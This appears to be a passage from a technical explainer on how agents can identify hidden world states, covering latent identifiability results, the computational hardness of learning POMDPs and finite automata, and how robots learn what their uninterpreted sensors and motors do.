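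Auxiliary signals can also help. These are things the agent can observe that alter how the hidden variables behave but not how they produce readings. The time of day might be one, or the identity of the person wearing a sensor. For each value $\tau$ of the signal, the log-probability of an observation is a sum of terms for the hidden variables, plus a term for how the sensor stretches space. The stretching is the same for every $\tau$, so it cancels when the agent subtracts the log-probability of the same observation under a reference value, 0. What remains is

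$$\sum_i (\lambda_{\tau,i} - \lambda_{0,i})\, q_i(s_i)$$

where $\lambda_{\tau,i}$ describes how variable $i$ behaves under signal $\tau$, and $q_i$ is a fixed function of that variable. Each value of the signal gives one such equation. With more values than hidden variables, and enough difference between them, any two models that fit the data must agree on the $q_i(s_i)$ up to a linear mixture, which ordinary ICA can undo. In the simplest cases $q_i$ is the square, so the agent learns how large each variable is but not its sign.

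An agent can also intervene. Suppose two standard Gaussian variables have a correlation of 0.6. "$x_2$ is 0.6 times $x_1$ plus noise" and "$x_1$ is 0.6 times $x_2$ plus noise" fit the data equally well, so the agent cannot tell by watching which variable is the cause. If the agent sets $x_1$ to 1 itself, $x_2$ will average 0.6 in the first case and 0 in the second. Several research groups have proved that hidden variables can also be identified using interventions. *From Generalist to Specialist Representation* (Zheng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) points out that such results require some control over the process that generates the data, which an agent has through its actions.

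### Learning by predicting a representation

Many recent world models predict their latent representation of the next image rather than its pixels. Such a model can make prediction trivial by giving every image the same representation. LeJEPA, which Randall Balestriero and Yann LeCun introduced in 2025, prevents this by pushing the latent variables towards a standard Gaussian distribution, in which each variable has mean 0 and variance 1 and the variables are uncorrelated.

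Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, proved that this combination can recover the hidden variables if they are themselves standard Gaussian and each has the same correlation $\rho$ between one moment and the next. Any function of such variables splits into linear, quadratic, cubic and higher parts, which have correlations of $\rho$, $\rho^2$, $\rho^3$ and so on from one moment to the next. If $\rho$ is 0.9, a linear encoding reaches a correlation of 0.9, while one with 80% of its variance in the linear part and 20% in the quadratic part reaches only $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.81 = 0.882$. The best encoding is therefore purely linear, and the Gaussian requirement then leaves only rotations and reflections of the true variables.

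The Gaussian is also the only distribution with this guarantee among worlds whose hidden variables evolve independently with additive noise. This is consistent with the Gaussian being the one distribution for which ICA fails, because ICA tries to recover the individual variables, while the LeJEPA result recovers them only up to a rotation. All the variables have the same correlation over time, as in the earlier 0.7 case.

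Klindt and colleagues proved that a planner whose objective depends only on distances chooses the same actions in the rotated coordinates as in the true ones. But a goal about a specific variable, such as keeping a temperature below a limit, still requires someone to work out which direction in the learned space represents temperature.

In simulations with up to 2,048 hidden variables, a linear readout of the learned representation accounted for more than 99.9% of the variation in those variables. For a simulated arm with two joints, the figure reached 95% when the joint angles were sampled to match the theory. With recordings of the arm moving towards goals, it never exceeded 50%, because those movements covered the possible positions unevenly and violated several of the theory's assumptions.

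### The theorem for agents that act

Klindt and colleagues left open whether a model can also learn what actions do. In July 2026, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models*, gave conditions under which it can. In their setting, the hidden state $z$ is a list of numbers that changes by a linear rule, and the agent sees it through an unknown function $g$:

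$$z' = Az + Ba + \text{noise}, \qquad x = g(z)$$

The matrix $A$ determines how the state evolves by itself, and $B$ determines how the action $a$ changes it. States and actions are jointly Gaussian, and the state keeps a standard Gaussian distribution over time. The function $g$ may be very nonlinear but must be invertible, so that two different states never give the same observation.

The learner has an encoder $h$, which turns observations into internal variables, and a predictor $F$. It minimises the average of

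$$\lVert h(x') - F(h(x), a) \rVert^2$$

while keeping $h(x)$ standard Gaussian. Zhang and colleagues proved that if two margins are positive, every best solution satisfies

$$h(g(z)) = Qz, \qquad F(h(g(z)), a) = Q(Az + Ba)$$

for some rotation or reflection $Q$. The learner then has the true state in rotated coordinates and the average effect of every action, including actions far from any in its data.

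The representation margin determines whether the encoder finds the true state. Let $R$ be the predictable covariance, which is the covariance of $Az + Ba$, the part of the next state that the present state and action determine. Every direction of the state has variance 1, so an eigenvalue of 0.6 means that 60% of the variation in one direction is predictable a step ahead. The margin is

$$\gamma = \lambda_{\min}(R) - \lambda_{\max}(R)^2$$

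The square appears because the predictability of a quadratic or higher function of the state is at most the square of the largest eigenvalue. When the margin is positive, even the least predictable true direction is more predictable than any such function, so replacing a true variable with one of these functions always increases the loss.

| Eigenvalues of $R$ | Smallest | Largest, squared | Margin | Condition |
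|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.49 | 0.11 | met |
| 0.5 and 0.81 | 0.5 | 0.656 | −0.156 | not met |

With eigenvalues of 0.5 and 0.81, a quadratic function of the more predictable variable would be about 66% predictable, while the other true variable is only 50% predictable. An encoder trained only to predict might therefore represent the more predictable variable twice, once linearly and once quadratically, and lose the other. This happens only when some parts of the world are much more predictable than others. If all the eigenvalues are equal, the margin is always positive, because a number between 0 and 1 is larger than its square.

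Learning may still succeed when the margin is negative. For example, the constraint on $h$ already excludes the simplest curved substitute, because the square of a Gaussian variable isn't Gaussian. In experiments that held one eigenvalue at 0.6 and raised the other from 0.1 to 0.6, the errors shrank smoothly, including where the margin crossed zero. A small positive margin gives only a weak guarantee when training stops short of the best solution. The bound on the error in the representation is then proportional to the remaining loss divided by $\gamma$, so a margin of 0.11 multiplies the remaining loss by about nine.

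### Why an agent has to vary its actions

The action margin is the smallest amount of variation left in any direction of action once the state is known:

$$\alpha = \lambda_{\min}\big(\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Cov}(a \mid z)]\big)$$

It is zero if the state completely fixes some part of the action. Suppose $z$ is a car's distance from the centre of its lane, and the true rule is $z' = 0.9z + 0.5a$ plus noise. The driver always steers by $a = -0.8z$, so the data follow $z' = 0.9z - 0.4z = 0.5z$ plus noise. A model with $A = 0.5$ and $B = 0$, in which steering does nothing, fits these data as well as the true rule does. So does a model with $A = 0.1$ and $B = -0.5$, in which steering works backwards. If the car is in the centre and the driver steers by 1, the true rule and these two models predict average next positions of 0.5, 0 and −0.5 respectively.

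In general, when $a = Kz$, the data determine only the sum $A + BK$. More driving of the same kind doesn't help, even if the encoder has recovered the state perfectly. (Inferring people's values from their behaviour runs into a similar ambiguity, because different values can lead to the same choices.)

A little randomness in the actions makes $B$ identifiable, but only weakly. Zhang and colleagues considered actions that vary randomly with standard deviation $\sigma$, for which $\alpha = \sigma^2$. They constructed predictors whose extra error is $\delta$ on the agent's usual actions and $\delta/\sigma^2$ on actions with a standard deviation of 1 around the same average. With $\sigma = 0.1$, the extra error is a hundred times larger on the more varied actions. Not every predictor is this bad, but good performance on the usual actions doesn't rule out such errors.

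Their simulations, which used two-dimensional states and four different observation functions, showed the same tendency. When the training actions had no random variation, the models predicted the results of the usual actions accurately and those of other actions badly. A planner that used the models to choose among 210 sequences of actions missed its goals when the training actions had varied little, and nearly always reached them when the actions had varied a lot. A skilled agent tends to do the same thing in the same situation, so recordings of its behaviour are a poor way to learn what actions do, and a learner needs to try some actions that it would not otherwise take.

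The theorem covers only linear, Gaussian worlds, and it concerns the best solution with unlimited data, which real training may not reach. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) found that none of the models they tested faithfully captured even simple simulated dynamics.

### When the sensors lose information

For an agent with limited senses, the theorem's most serious restriction is that $g$ must be invertible. This means that each observation must contain the full state, hidden only by a change of coordinates. The two dark cells of the ring violate this assumption. Zhang and colleagues list partial observation as future work.

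Memory can sometimes recover information missing from a single observation, as it does in the ring. In *One-Step Next-Latent Prediction Is Not a World Model*, Wang, Cai and Hong (2026) considered a point that moves around a circle by a fixed angle at each step, while the agent sees only the point's horizontal position. A single reading doesn't show whether the point is on the upper or lower half, so it doesn't determine the next reading. Two consecutive readings determine the full state, unless the angle is a multiple of a half turn. When the team added a little noise to both the motion and the readings, a network that used only the current reading had an average squared error of 0.778 sixteen steps ahead, compared with 0.056 for a network that used the last eight readings.

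Even a long history of observations can't reveal something that left no trace in it. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) uses the example of a cooking robot that is trained only on camera images and must avoid overheating the food. If an engineer includes temperature in the robot's model, the robot can at least track its uncertainty about the temperature. But a model that learns its variables from images may have none for temperature, and then it can't represent that uncertainty.

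Even unlimited experience may not determine the hidden states. *Toward Learning POMDPs Beyond Full-Rank Actions and State Observability* (2026) constructs two different environments, each with three hidden states, that produce the same data in the limit for an agent acting at random. A model of either one could still predict future readings, which may be enough for planning when the goals concern readings. But nobody could use such a model to set a goal about a particular hidden state, because the data don't determine which state is which.

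### Settling for less than the full state

An agent may not need the full state. A robot picking up a cup needs the positions of the cup and its gripper, but not the lighting or the texture of the table. Zheng and colleagues proved that a learner can separate the variables that matter for a task from the rest, even without interventions or any dependence over time. The learner must fit the data while linking each task to as few internal variables as possible. Under some technical conditions, the internal variables linked to a task then contain all the information in the relevant true variables and none from the irrelevant ones. Each internal variable may still mix several of the relevant true variables.

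In one test, the team trained an image generator on pictures of cats, with tasks such as "wearing glasses" and "wearing a hat". With the preference for few links, each task changed mainly the intended feature, whereas without it the cat's colour could change as well. This is consistent with the result of Locatello and colleagues, because the tasks act as an extra signal and the theorem recovers only groups of variables. But the theorem, too, assumes that the observations lose no information about the state.

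*Textual Belief States for World Models* studies lossy observations and seeks only a summary of the past that is good enough for prediction. Its test environments, TextWorld and ScienceWorld, are text games that describe only part of the situation at each step. A language model summarizes the history, and a "strict" design makes every prediction using only that summary and the next action. If such a model predicts the next observation perfectly, the summary must contain everything in the history that matters for that prediction. Otherwise, two histories that needed different predictions would share a summary, and the model would make a wrong prediction for at least one of them.

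This is weaker than identifying the hidden state, since many different summaries can pass the test, and all of them can omit a fact that doesn't affect the next observation. The study scored the summaries from 0 to 1 against the facts the games used to produce their descriptions. After nine predicted steps on TextWorld, a strict model with four billion parameters scored 0.21, against 0.11 for a leaky one that could also look at the history. With the largest model on ScienceWorld, the strict version scored 0.50 and the leaky one 0.26. Closing the leak roughly doubled the scores, but even the better summaries still omitted many relevant facts or got them wrong.

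## Why can the search take impossibly long even when an answer exists?

An agent may fail to discover a structure even when enough data would settle it. It may need too many interactions to collect the data, or too much computation to work out what the data imply. It could lack data even with unlimited computing power, or have all the data it needs and still take billions of years to work out the structure.

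### A lock that gives no hints

Suppose an agent has to open a combination lock by making 20 moves, choosing from four actions each time. Only one sequence opens the lock. Right and wrong moves look the same until the end, when the lock either opens or resets. There are $4^{20}$ sequences, or about 1.1 trillion. On average the agent has to try half of them, which takes more than 17,000 years at one attempt per second.

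*When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?* (Liu, Chung and colleagues, 2022) uses a very simple environment to explain why learning partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs) takes exponentially many attempts in general. At each step there are two hidden states, "good" and "bad". The right action keeps the agent in the good state, and any other action leads to the bad state, where the agent stays for the rest of the attempt. If there are $A$ actions and $H$ steps, the number of attempts that any method needs grows like $A$ raised to a multiple of $H$, because a failed attempt rules out only the sequence of actions that the agent has just tried.

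Forty observations would be enough to find the combination if each one halved the remaining possibilities. A light that showed whether each move was right would also make the lock easy, because each failure would rule out one action at one step, and the agent would fail at most 60 times.

A method that works for every POMDP has to work for locks too, so its guarantee can't be better than this. Guarantees are much better when the agent sees the full state. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of such results, gives the number of attempts as roughly proportional to

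$$\frac{S A H^3}{\varepsilon^2}$$

where $S$ is the number of states and $\varepsilon$ is how far below the best possible reward the agent may fall. Doubling the number of steps multiplies this by eight. Doubling the length of the lock squares the number of sequences, from about $10^{12}$ to about $10^{24}$.

The result is about the worst case, so a suitable prior can still help with a particular lock. If the combination is the same move 20 times, an agent that tries simple sequences first will open it almost at once.

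### Finding the smallest machine

The computation can take too long even when the agent already has its data. A finite automaton is a machine with a limited number of states, each of which gives the answer "yes" or "no". Each input moves the machine from one state to another. The ring of three cells is an automaton with one input, if "light" counts as yes. An agent that prefers simple explanations would look for the smallest automaton that fits its records.

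Mark Gold proved in 1978 that deciding whether an automaton of a given size fits a set of records is NP-complete. For NP-complete problems, a proposed answer is easy to check, but nobody knows a fast way to find one in every case. "Fast" here means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. The agent can check an automaton by running it on the records, but with ten states and two inputs, there are $10^{20}$ ways to fill in the table that gives the next state for each state and input.

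Gold's problem allows records from many separate runs. *Learning Deterministic Finite-State Machines from the Prefixes of a Single String* (Dumitru, Yoshinaka and Shinohara, 2026) proved that the problem remains NP-complete when the records come from one unbroken sequence with a label after each symbol. An agent with a single stream of readings is in a similar position.

Despite these results, an agent can always build a larger automaton that fits by memorising the records, but that automaton is useless for predicting anything new. Leonard Pitt and Manfred Warmuth showed in 1993 that, unless NP-complete problems have fast solutions, no fast method can guarantee finding a fitting automaton whose size is within any fixed power of the smallest possible size. Practical methods, including those that learn hidden states from a passive stream, therefore look for a good fit without a guarantee that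 it is close to the smallest.

### Predicting without finding the machine

Kearns and Valiant showed in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata* (1994) that an agent can't avoid the difficulty by using some other predictor, such as a neural network, instead of an automaton. Their learner receives random strings, each labeled yes or no by a hidden automaton, and has to predict the labels of further strings from the same source.

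In public-key cryptography, Alice publishes a procedure for encrypting messages and keeps the decryption key secret. Eve, an eavesdropper, can use the procedure to encrypt as many messages of her own as she likes. Each coded message, paired with its original, is a labelled example of decryption. If Eve could quickly learn to decrypt from such examples, she could read the messages other people send to Alice. So if the code is secure, nobody can learn its decryption function quickly from examples.

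Kearns and Valiant simplified the decryption functions until automata of moderate size could compute them. A fast method for learning automata would therefore break RSA, a widely used code. This holds even if the method predicts only slightly better than guessing, and whatever form its predictor takes.

Eve has enough information but lacks the computing power to use it. An automaton with 100 states and two inputs takes about 1,430 bits to write down, so by the same halving argument as for Solomonoff induction, a learner with unlimited computing power would make at most about 1,430 mistakes. In the lock example, by contrast, the computation is trivial and the agent lacks data.

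More detailed feedback doesn't necessarily help. *Hardness of Learning Regular Languages in the Next Symbol Prediction Setting* (Bhattamishra, Blunsom and Kanade, 2025) considers a learner that is also told, after every symbol, which next symbols could still lead to a "yes". For some simple rules, one example with this feedback reveals the entire rule. But the team could alter any automaton that reads strings of a fixed length so that it reads one more symbol. The altered automaton accepts every string that ends in 1, and accepts a string that ends in 0 only if the original would have accepted the string without that 0. For every symbol before the last, both 0 and 1 could still lead to a "yes", so the extra feedback doesn't help. The team had argued in 2023 that fast learning was possible in this setting, but later found the claim was wrong.

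The cryptographic results assume that the codes are secure and that the learner can't choose its own examples. They also concern a method that must work for every automaton of moderate size, so they don't imply that any particular environment is hard to predict.

### Letting the learner ask questions

*Diversity-Based Inference of Finite Automata* (Rivest and Schapire, 1987) studies learners that can experiment, which Gold's learner cannot. The best-known method of this kind is Dana Angluin's L*, also from 1987. It uses two kinds of question, described in the University of Oxford's *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries*. In a membership query, the learner chooses a sequence of inputs and asks for the answer at the end. In an equivalence query, it proposes an automaton, and a teacher either confirms it or gives a counterexample, a sequence that the automaton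 gets wrong.

Suppose the hidden machine is a lamp that is initially off and has two inputs, "press" and "wait". Pressing switches it on or off, and waiting changes nothing. L* first tests the empty sequence and finds the lamp off. It then tries each input once. After "wait" the lamp is still off, which matches the first state, but after "press" it is on, so L* adds a second state. From there, "press" turns the lamp off and "wait" leaves it on, and both results match known states. L* now has a complete two-state machine, which the teacher confirms. The process took five membership queries and one equivalence query.

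The lamp is easy because its two states look different. In the ring, two of the cells look the same. If the agent starts in cell A, its first reading is dark and so is the reading after one step. L* therefore proposes a machine with one state, which is always dark. The teacher replies that two steps give light. L* then notices that the start and the cell one step later can't be the same state, because one further step gives dark from the first and light from the second. It adds "take one more step" as a test for every position:

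| Steps from the start | Reading | Reading after one more step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | dark | dark |
| 1 | dark | light |
| 2 | light | dark |
| 3 | dark | dark |

The row for three steps matches the row for none, so L* treats the third step as leading back to the start. It has now identified all three cells, including the two dark ones, without a map. *Learning Automata* (2024) gives the general procedure, which repeatedly checks that every new row matches a known state and that matching rows still match after any further input. Angluin proved that L* always finds the smallest correct automaton, and that the number of queries grows only polynomially with the number of states and the length of the longest counterexample.

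With a teacher's help, L* can learn the 20-move lock quickly, because the lock is an automaton with only 22 states. L* first proposes that the lock never opens, and the teacher replies with the only counterexample, which is the combination itself. Without a teacher, the agent would have to search a trillion sequences for it.

Experiments don't always make learning fast. Angluin and Kharitonov's *When Won't Membership Queries Help?* considers intersections of automata, which answer "yes" only when each of several hidden automata does. If standard encryption is secure, no fast method can learn to predict these answers in general, even if it chooses its own inputs.

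### Learning without a reset

Every membership query in L* starts from the same state. A robot usually can't return the world to an earlier state, so it needs another way to know that two experiments began in the same state.

Rivest and Schapire (1989), in *Inference of Finite Automata Using Homing Sequences*, solved this with a homing sequence, a fixed sequence of actions whose readings reveal where the agent has ended up. Every finite automaton has one. In the ring, one step is enough if the agent takes a reading before and after it. The agent can use the sequence without a map, as long as it knows that the same readings always mean the same final cell.

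An agent that doesn't know the machine doesn't know a homing sequence either, so it starts by guessing one. It runs a separate copy of L* for each set of readings that the guessed sequence can produce. After each use of the sequence, it continues with the copy for the readings it has just seen. If one copy gets two different answers to the same question, the same readings must have come from two different final states. The agent then lengthens the sequence to tell those states apart. This process is fast, but it still needs a teacher to provide counterexamples.

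Dana Ron and Ronitt Rubinfeld also removed the teacher in *Exactly Learning Automata of Small Cover Time* (1997). Their method works only if a random walk soon visits every state. A random walk does this in the ring, but in the lock it almost never reaches the open state.

### Observations that reveal the state

Real sensors often provide more than a yes or no. If every observation can come from only one hidden state, the agent faces no aliasing, although it still has to learn which observations belong together. *Kinematic State Abstraction and Provably Efficient Rich-Observation Reinforcement Learning* (Misra, Henaff and colleagues, 2019) introduces HOMER, a method for such environments. HOMER trains a network to distinguish real transitions from fake ones while forcing it to sort observations into a small number of groups. It then learns a way to reach each group and explores one step further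 from there. The search time for each step is therefore added to the total instead of multiplying it.

The team tested HOMER on a lock with 100 steps and ten actions, where random actions succeed with probability $10^{-100}$. Each step had two good states, usually with different correct actions, and the next good state was chosen at random. Wrong actions sometimes earned a small reward, to draw the agent away from the combination. The agent observed noisy lists of numbers that scrambled the state but still allowed it to be recovered. Two standard reinforcement learning methods failed on locks with more than three steps. With a bonus for novelty, they solved locks with 25 steps but not 50. HOMER solved the 100-step lock and made only one mistake in grouping the states.

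An observation can also be useful when it gives only a hint. Suppose the 20-move lock has a lamp that glows green 55% of the time in a good state and 45% of the time in a bad one. One look at the lamp is weak evidence, but about a thousand attempts are enough to test one action at one step with an error rate below one in a thousand. Testing four actions at each of 20 steps then takes about 80,000 attempts, instead of hundreds of billions.

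Jin, Kakade and colleagues (2020) proved a general result of this kind in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning of Undercomplete POMDPs*, and Liu and colleagues extended it. The result assumes that the matrix of probabilities of each observation in each hidden state has a smallest singular value of at least some positive number $\alpha$, so no two non-overlapping mixtures of hidden states produce the same pattern of observations. For the lamp, $\alpha$ is 0.1. Under this condition, the number of attempts grows only polynomially with the numbers of states, actions, observations and steps, and with $1/\alpha$.

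This condition fails whenever there are more hidden states than observations, as in the ring. Liu and colleagues handle this case by using sequences of $m$ observations, and two are enough for the ring. But the amount of experience needed may grow like $A^{m-1}$, and they proved that this is sometimes unavoidable. With four actions and evidence that takes ten observations to appear, the factor is $4^9$, or 262,144. An environment can therefore become a partial lock if mistakes take a long time to show.

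Their method keeps every model that fits the data nearly as well as the best one, and acts on whichever predicts the most reward. If the reward falls short of the prediction, the agent gets evidence against that model. This method uses attempts efficiently but not computation, because even choosing the best actions in a known POMDP is intractable in general. When hidden states change deterministically, Jin and colleagues have a method that is efficient in both attempts and computation.

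*Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (Dobson, Jog and Shiu, 2026) shows that planning is easier under a weak condition. The agent must be able to guess the state from one observation with at least some fixed probability of being right, whatever the state is. If that probability is 10%, there is a 99% chance that at least one of the last 44 guesses is right. The agent doesn't know which one, but it can keep probabilities over the possibilities instead of the whole history. The running time is quasipolynomial, which means that for a problem of size $K$ it grows roughly like $K^{\log K}$. For $K = 1{,}000$ this is about $10^{30}$, which is much less than $2^{1000}$ but still far too many steps for a computer. Under a standard assumption about computation, no method can do much better on all such problems.

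The original lock meets this condition, because a coin toss between "good" and "bad" is right half the time. Planning is easy for an agent that already knows the combination, but meeting the condition doesn't help an agent find it.

Steier's survey describes a similar gap across the field. The number of attempts needed is essentially known for small environments that the agent fully observes. For POMDPs, research has concentrated on special classes like those above. Steier advises treating the bounds on attempts as targets and checking separately whether the computation is feasible. Neural networks trained in the usual way mostly lack such guarantees.

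### Are the worst cases rare?

Natural environments may rarely behave like combination locks, because most mistakes have some effect that the agent can observe. Walking into a wall, for example, has an immediate effect. Liu and colleagues call the hard cases pathological and note that learning systems have succeeded at poker, StarCraft and some robotic tasks despite hidden information.

*Efficient Learning of Typical Finite Automata from Random Walks* (Freund, Kearns and colleagues, 1996) also gives mathematical support. It studies automata in which an adversary chooses how the states are connected, but the states' labels are random. Its learner learns nearly all such automata quickly from one random walk, without a reset. With random labels, two different states usually give different readings within a few steps, so these automata are very unlike a lock.

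However, the cryptographic results apply to more than a few rare cases, since a code would be of little use if most of its keys were easy to break. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (2025) explains that cryptographic assumptions give a distribution of problems that are hard on average. But these problems come from a source that people designed to be hard, so they don't show that natural environments are hard too.

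Randomness alone doesn't make an environment easy either. *On the Statistical Query Complexity of Learning Semiautomata* (2025) cites a 2010 result by Angluin and colleagues that no method relying only on a moderate number of statistics of the data can learn automata with random connections and random labels if an adversary chooses the learner's inputs. It was still an open problem whether the same is true for uniformly random inputs.

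So the reply is convincing for environments where hidden differences soon affect the readings, probably including much of the everyday physical world. It is weaker where the evidence comes late, and it fails where people deliberately hide information, as with passwords and encrypted messages. An agent also can't always tell which kind of environment it is in. After a million failures at the 20-move lock, it has ruled out less than one millionth of the sequences, and its observations are equally consistent with a lock that never opens.

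## How can an agent work out what its own sensors and motors do?

The methods for learning automata start from a short list of actions and readings, such as "press", "wait", "light" and "dark". A robot with uninterpreted sensors and motors receives and sends only unlabelled rows of numbers, so it must first work out which inputs belong together and what its outputs move.

*Map Learning with Uninterpreted Sensors and Effectors* (Pierce and Kuipers, 1997) describes a simulated robot that began from this starting point and learned a simple map of a room six metres by four. Of its 29 sensors, 24 measured the distance to the nearest object in different directions, up to a limit of one metre. Another gave the battery voltage, and the other four formed a compass. One of the distance sensors was broken and always read 0.2. Two motor signals set the speeds of the left and right treads, as on a tank.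 The learning program started with only the information that 29 numbers came in, two went out, and nothing changed while both outputs were zero.

### Grouping and arranging the sensors

The program began by choosing motor signals at random and holding each choice for one second. After five minutes it had 3,000 readings from every sensor. It then calculated the average difference between each pair of sensors at the same moment:

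$$d_{ij} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} |x_i(t) - x_j(t)|$$

It also compared how often each sensor gave each value. This comparison separates different kinds of sensor, such as a touch sensor that reads only 0 or 1 and a camera cell that reads many levels of brightness.

Neighbouring distance sensors usually point at the same stretch of wall, so their readings are similar. Sensors on opposite sides of the robot may have little in common, but a chain of similar neighbours connects them, and the program grouped together all sensors connected in this way. The 23 working distance sensors formed one group. The broken sensor, the battery and the four parts of the compass were each in a separate group.

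Next, the program looked for a way to position the distance sensors so that the distance between any two of them matched $d_{ij}$. An exact match can take up to 22 dimensions for 23 sensors, but most of these add very little accuracy. The program kept the dimensions before the sharpest drop in added accuracy, which left two. In two dimensions the sensors formed a ring, with a gap where the broken one was. When Pierce and Kuipers replaced the distance sensors with a small camera looking down at a picture, the same procedure recovered the camera's five-by-five grid of light sensors.

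The procedure relies on neighbouring sensors measuring nearly the same thing, and uses no information about walls, light or the shape of the robot. A similar expectation, that change is smooth, helps young chicks recognise objects.

### Finding the independent movements

Once the program has a layout, it can detect motion, because a pattern of readings that passes from one sensor to the next must be moving relative to the robot. The program estimated this motion at each sensor as

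$$v = -E_t\,E_p$$

where $E_t$ is how fast the sensor's reading is changing, and $E_p$ points in the direction in which readings rise across the layout. If readings rise to the right and the reading at this sensor is falling, for example, the pattern is moving right.

The program spent 20 minutes trying many combinations of the two motor signals and averaged the motion that each one produced around the ring. It then used principal component analysis, which finds a few basic patterns that can be mixed to approximate all the others. The strongest pattern was a rotation and the next was forward movement. The program searched for motor signals that produce each pattern by itself, and found (−0.66, 0.74) for rotation and (0.74, 0.68) for forward movement. These signals run the treads in opposite directions to turn the robot and in the same direction to drive it forward.

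Pierce and Kuipers also tested a robot whose two motor signals controlled turning and advancing directly. The program found the same two movements, because it defines a movement by its effect on the sensors rather than by the signals that cause it.

### From movements to a map

The robot also needed signals to steer by. The program created candidates by repeatedly applying a few general operations to its data, such as taking the smallest value in a group, or finding a low point in the layout and following it as it moved. It then tested whether it could predict how each candidate would change when the robot turned or advanced.

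The only candidates that passed were the values at low points in the ring. An observer would call such a value the distance to a nearby wall, although the program has no concept of walls. Turning doesn't change the value. Advancing reduces it when the low point is at the front of the ring, increases it when the low point is at the back, and leaves it the same when the low point is directly to one side.

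These rules are enough for simple control laws. The robot can approach a wall until it reaches a chosen distance, turn until the low point is at its side, and then advance along the wall. Small errors would gradually take it off course, so the program also tested slight turns while the robot advanced. It learned that turning changes how quickly the robot's distance from the wall grows or shrinks, and it used this to correct the robot's course.

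Finally, the program reduced the continuous room to a finite set of states. It ran each behaviour until the behaviour ended or another became possible, and stored the sensor readings at that point as a "view". It treated sufficiently similar readings as the same view. It then recorded how behaviours connected the views, for example "from view 5, following the wall leads to view 6". During a trip around the room, with a person choosing the behaviours, the program identified 12 views and recognised one of them when the robot returned to it.

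An agent could now apply the methods for learning automata, although Pierce and Kuipers described this last stage without carrying it out. The agent would still need a way to tell apart places that produce the same view.

### What the method takes for granted

The most important assumption is that motor signals have smooth effects. Almost everywhere, the rates at which the readings change must be roughly proportional to the motor signals:

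$$\dot{x} \approx M u$$

Here $\dot{x}$ contains the rates of change, $u$ contains the motor signals, and the matrix $M$ may differ from place to place. The program assumes that tiny changes in a signal don't have large, erratic effects, because otherwise its averages and straight-line fits would be meaningless. Real sonar can break this assumption because smooth surfaces reflect sound the way a mirror reflects light.

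The simulated world was also static apart from the robot, which had noiseless sensors and stopped as soon as its motor signals went to zero. The researchers also supplied the operations for building candidates and the general form of the control laws. So although the program had no knowledge of its body at the start, it did have a good deal of mathematics suited to robots of this kind.

Two further experiments showed how the method can fail. In a room six metres long and half a metre wide, sensors on opposite sides of the robot often gave similar readings. The program calculated that the sensors needed a four-dimensional layout, and it found three independent movements when there were only two. So the layout describes how the signals are related in the places the robot has visited, which may not match how the sensors are arranged on its body.

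In a circular room, the program correctly identified turning and advancing but found nothing it could use to steer. A robot that drives straight ahead beside a curved wall soon gets closer to it, so advancing no longer kept the distance constant. Driving in a curve might have worked, but the program considered only its two basic movements.

What the program learned did transfer between less unusual rooms. The model of its sensors and motors that it learned in a cluttered room still worked in a T-shaped one, where it relearned only the behaviours. Those behaviours then worked in an empty rectangular room without further learning.

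Later researchers relaxed some of these assumptions on physical robots. In 2006, Lars Olsson, Chrystopher Nehaniv and Daniel Polani worked with a Sony robot dog. They measured the distance between two sensors by how much each one's readings reveal about the other's, rather than by the average difference between the readings. Two sensors that always give opposite readings are far apart by the old measure but close by the new one. After moving randomly for a while, the dog could make simple movements guided by its camera.

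Joseph Modayil and Benjamin Kuipers dropped the requirement that nothing except the robot moves. Their robot used a laser rangefinder to map whatever stayed still, and grouped readings that did not match the map into objects. By 2008 it could also learn which of its actions reliably changed those objects. This work relied on a spatial map, so it addressed a later stage of the problem than interpreting the unlabelled row of numbers.

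### Counting the dimensions of space

Pierce and Kuipers's program arranged its sensors in a space, but its designers had built in the idea of arranging things in space. The mathematician Henri Poincaré had suggested in the 1890s how an agent might arrive at that idea by itself. He identified changes in space as the ones that an agent can cancel by moving. If a cup moves left, its image shifts, and the agent can restore the original image by moving its eye left too, but no eye movement can restore the image if the cup changes colour.

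Philipona, O'Regan and Nadal (2003), in *Is there something out there?*, turned this idea into a way to count the dimensions of space. Suppose an eye can slide sideways and can widen its pupil, and it is looking at two lamps that can each slide sideways. The agent counts three things:

| What changes | Independent changes in the readings |
|---|---|
| Only the eye | 2 (both images shift together, or everything brightens) |
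| Only the lamps | 2 (one image shifts, or the other does) |
| Both | 3 (one image shifts, the other does, or everything brightens) |

If the eye and the lamps always caused different changes, the last number would be four. It is three, so either can cause $2 + 2 - 3 = 1$ kind of change, a shift of both images together. The agent's space therefore has one dimension. Widening the pupil doesn't add a dimension, because no movement of the lamps has the same effect.

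In *Perception of the structure of the physical world using unknown multimodal sensors*, Philipona, O'Regan and colleagues applied the method to a simulated rat's head with two eyes, two ears and eight whiskers. These gave 90 signals, which the researchers mixed at random to produce the program's 300 inputs. The program's 300 outputs controlled the head through another random mixture.

When the surroundings stayed still, the program found 14 independent changes in its inputs. There were 16 controls, but each eye's pupil and eyelids both simply altered the amount of light, so they counted as one. When the head stayed still and nine lights moved in three dimensions, there were $9 \times 3 = 27$ independent changes. Together there were 35, which gives

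$$14 + 27 - 35 = 6$$

Six is correct, because a rigid object in ordinary space can move in three directions and rotate about three axes. The program also found motor commands that moved the head in these six ways, but each command mixed movement with rotation. To separate the two, the program would have to examine how the result depends on the order of the movements, a step the simulation didn't include.

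The scrambling changed the readings but not which events had the same effect on them, so the count stayed the same. The method does need sensors that can register every movement of the surroundings, and periods in which only the head or only the surroundings move.

### Measuring distance with one light sensor

An agent that knows how many dimensions space has must still learn how far apart two places are. Terekhov and O'Regan (2019), in *Learning abstract perceptual notions*, explained how it could. Their agent is a tray with a single light sensor, which a muscle moves from side to side. The agent also receives a signal, $p$, that depends on the muscle's length, but it doesn't know how $p$ relates to the sensor's position. It scans its surroundings and records the brightness at each value of $p$.

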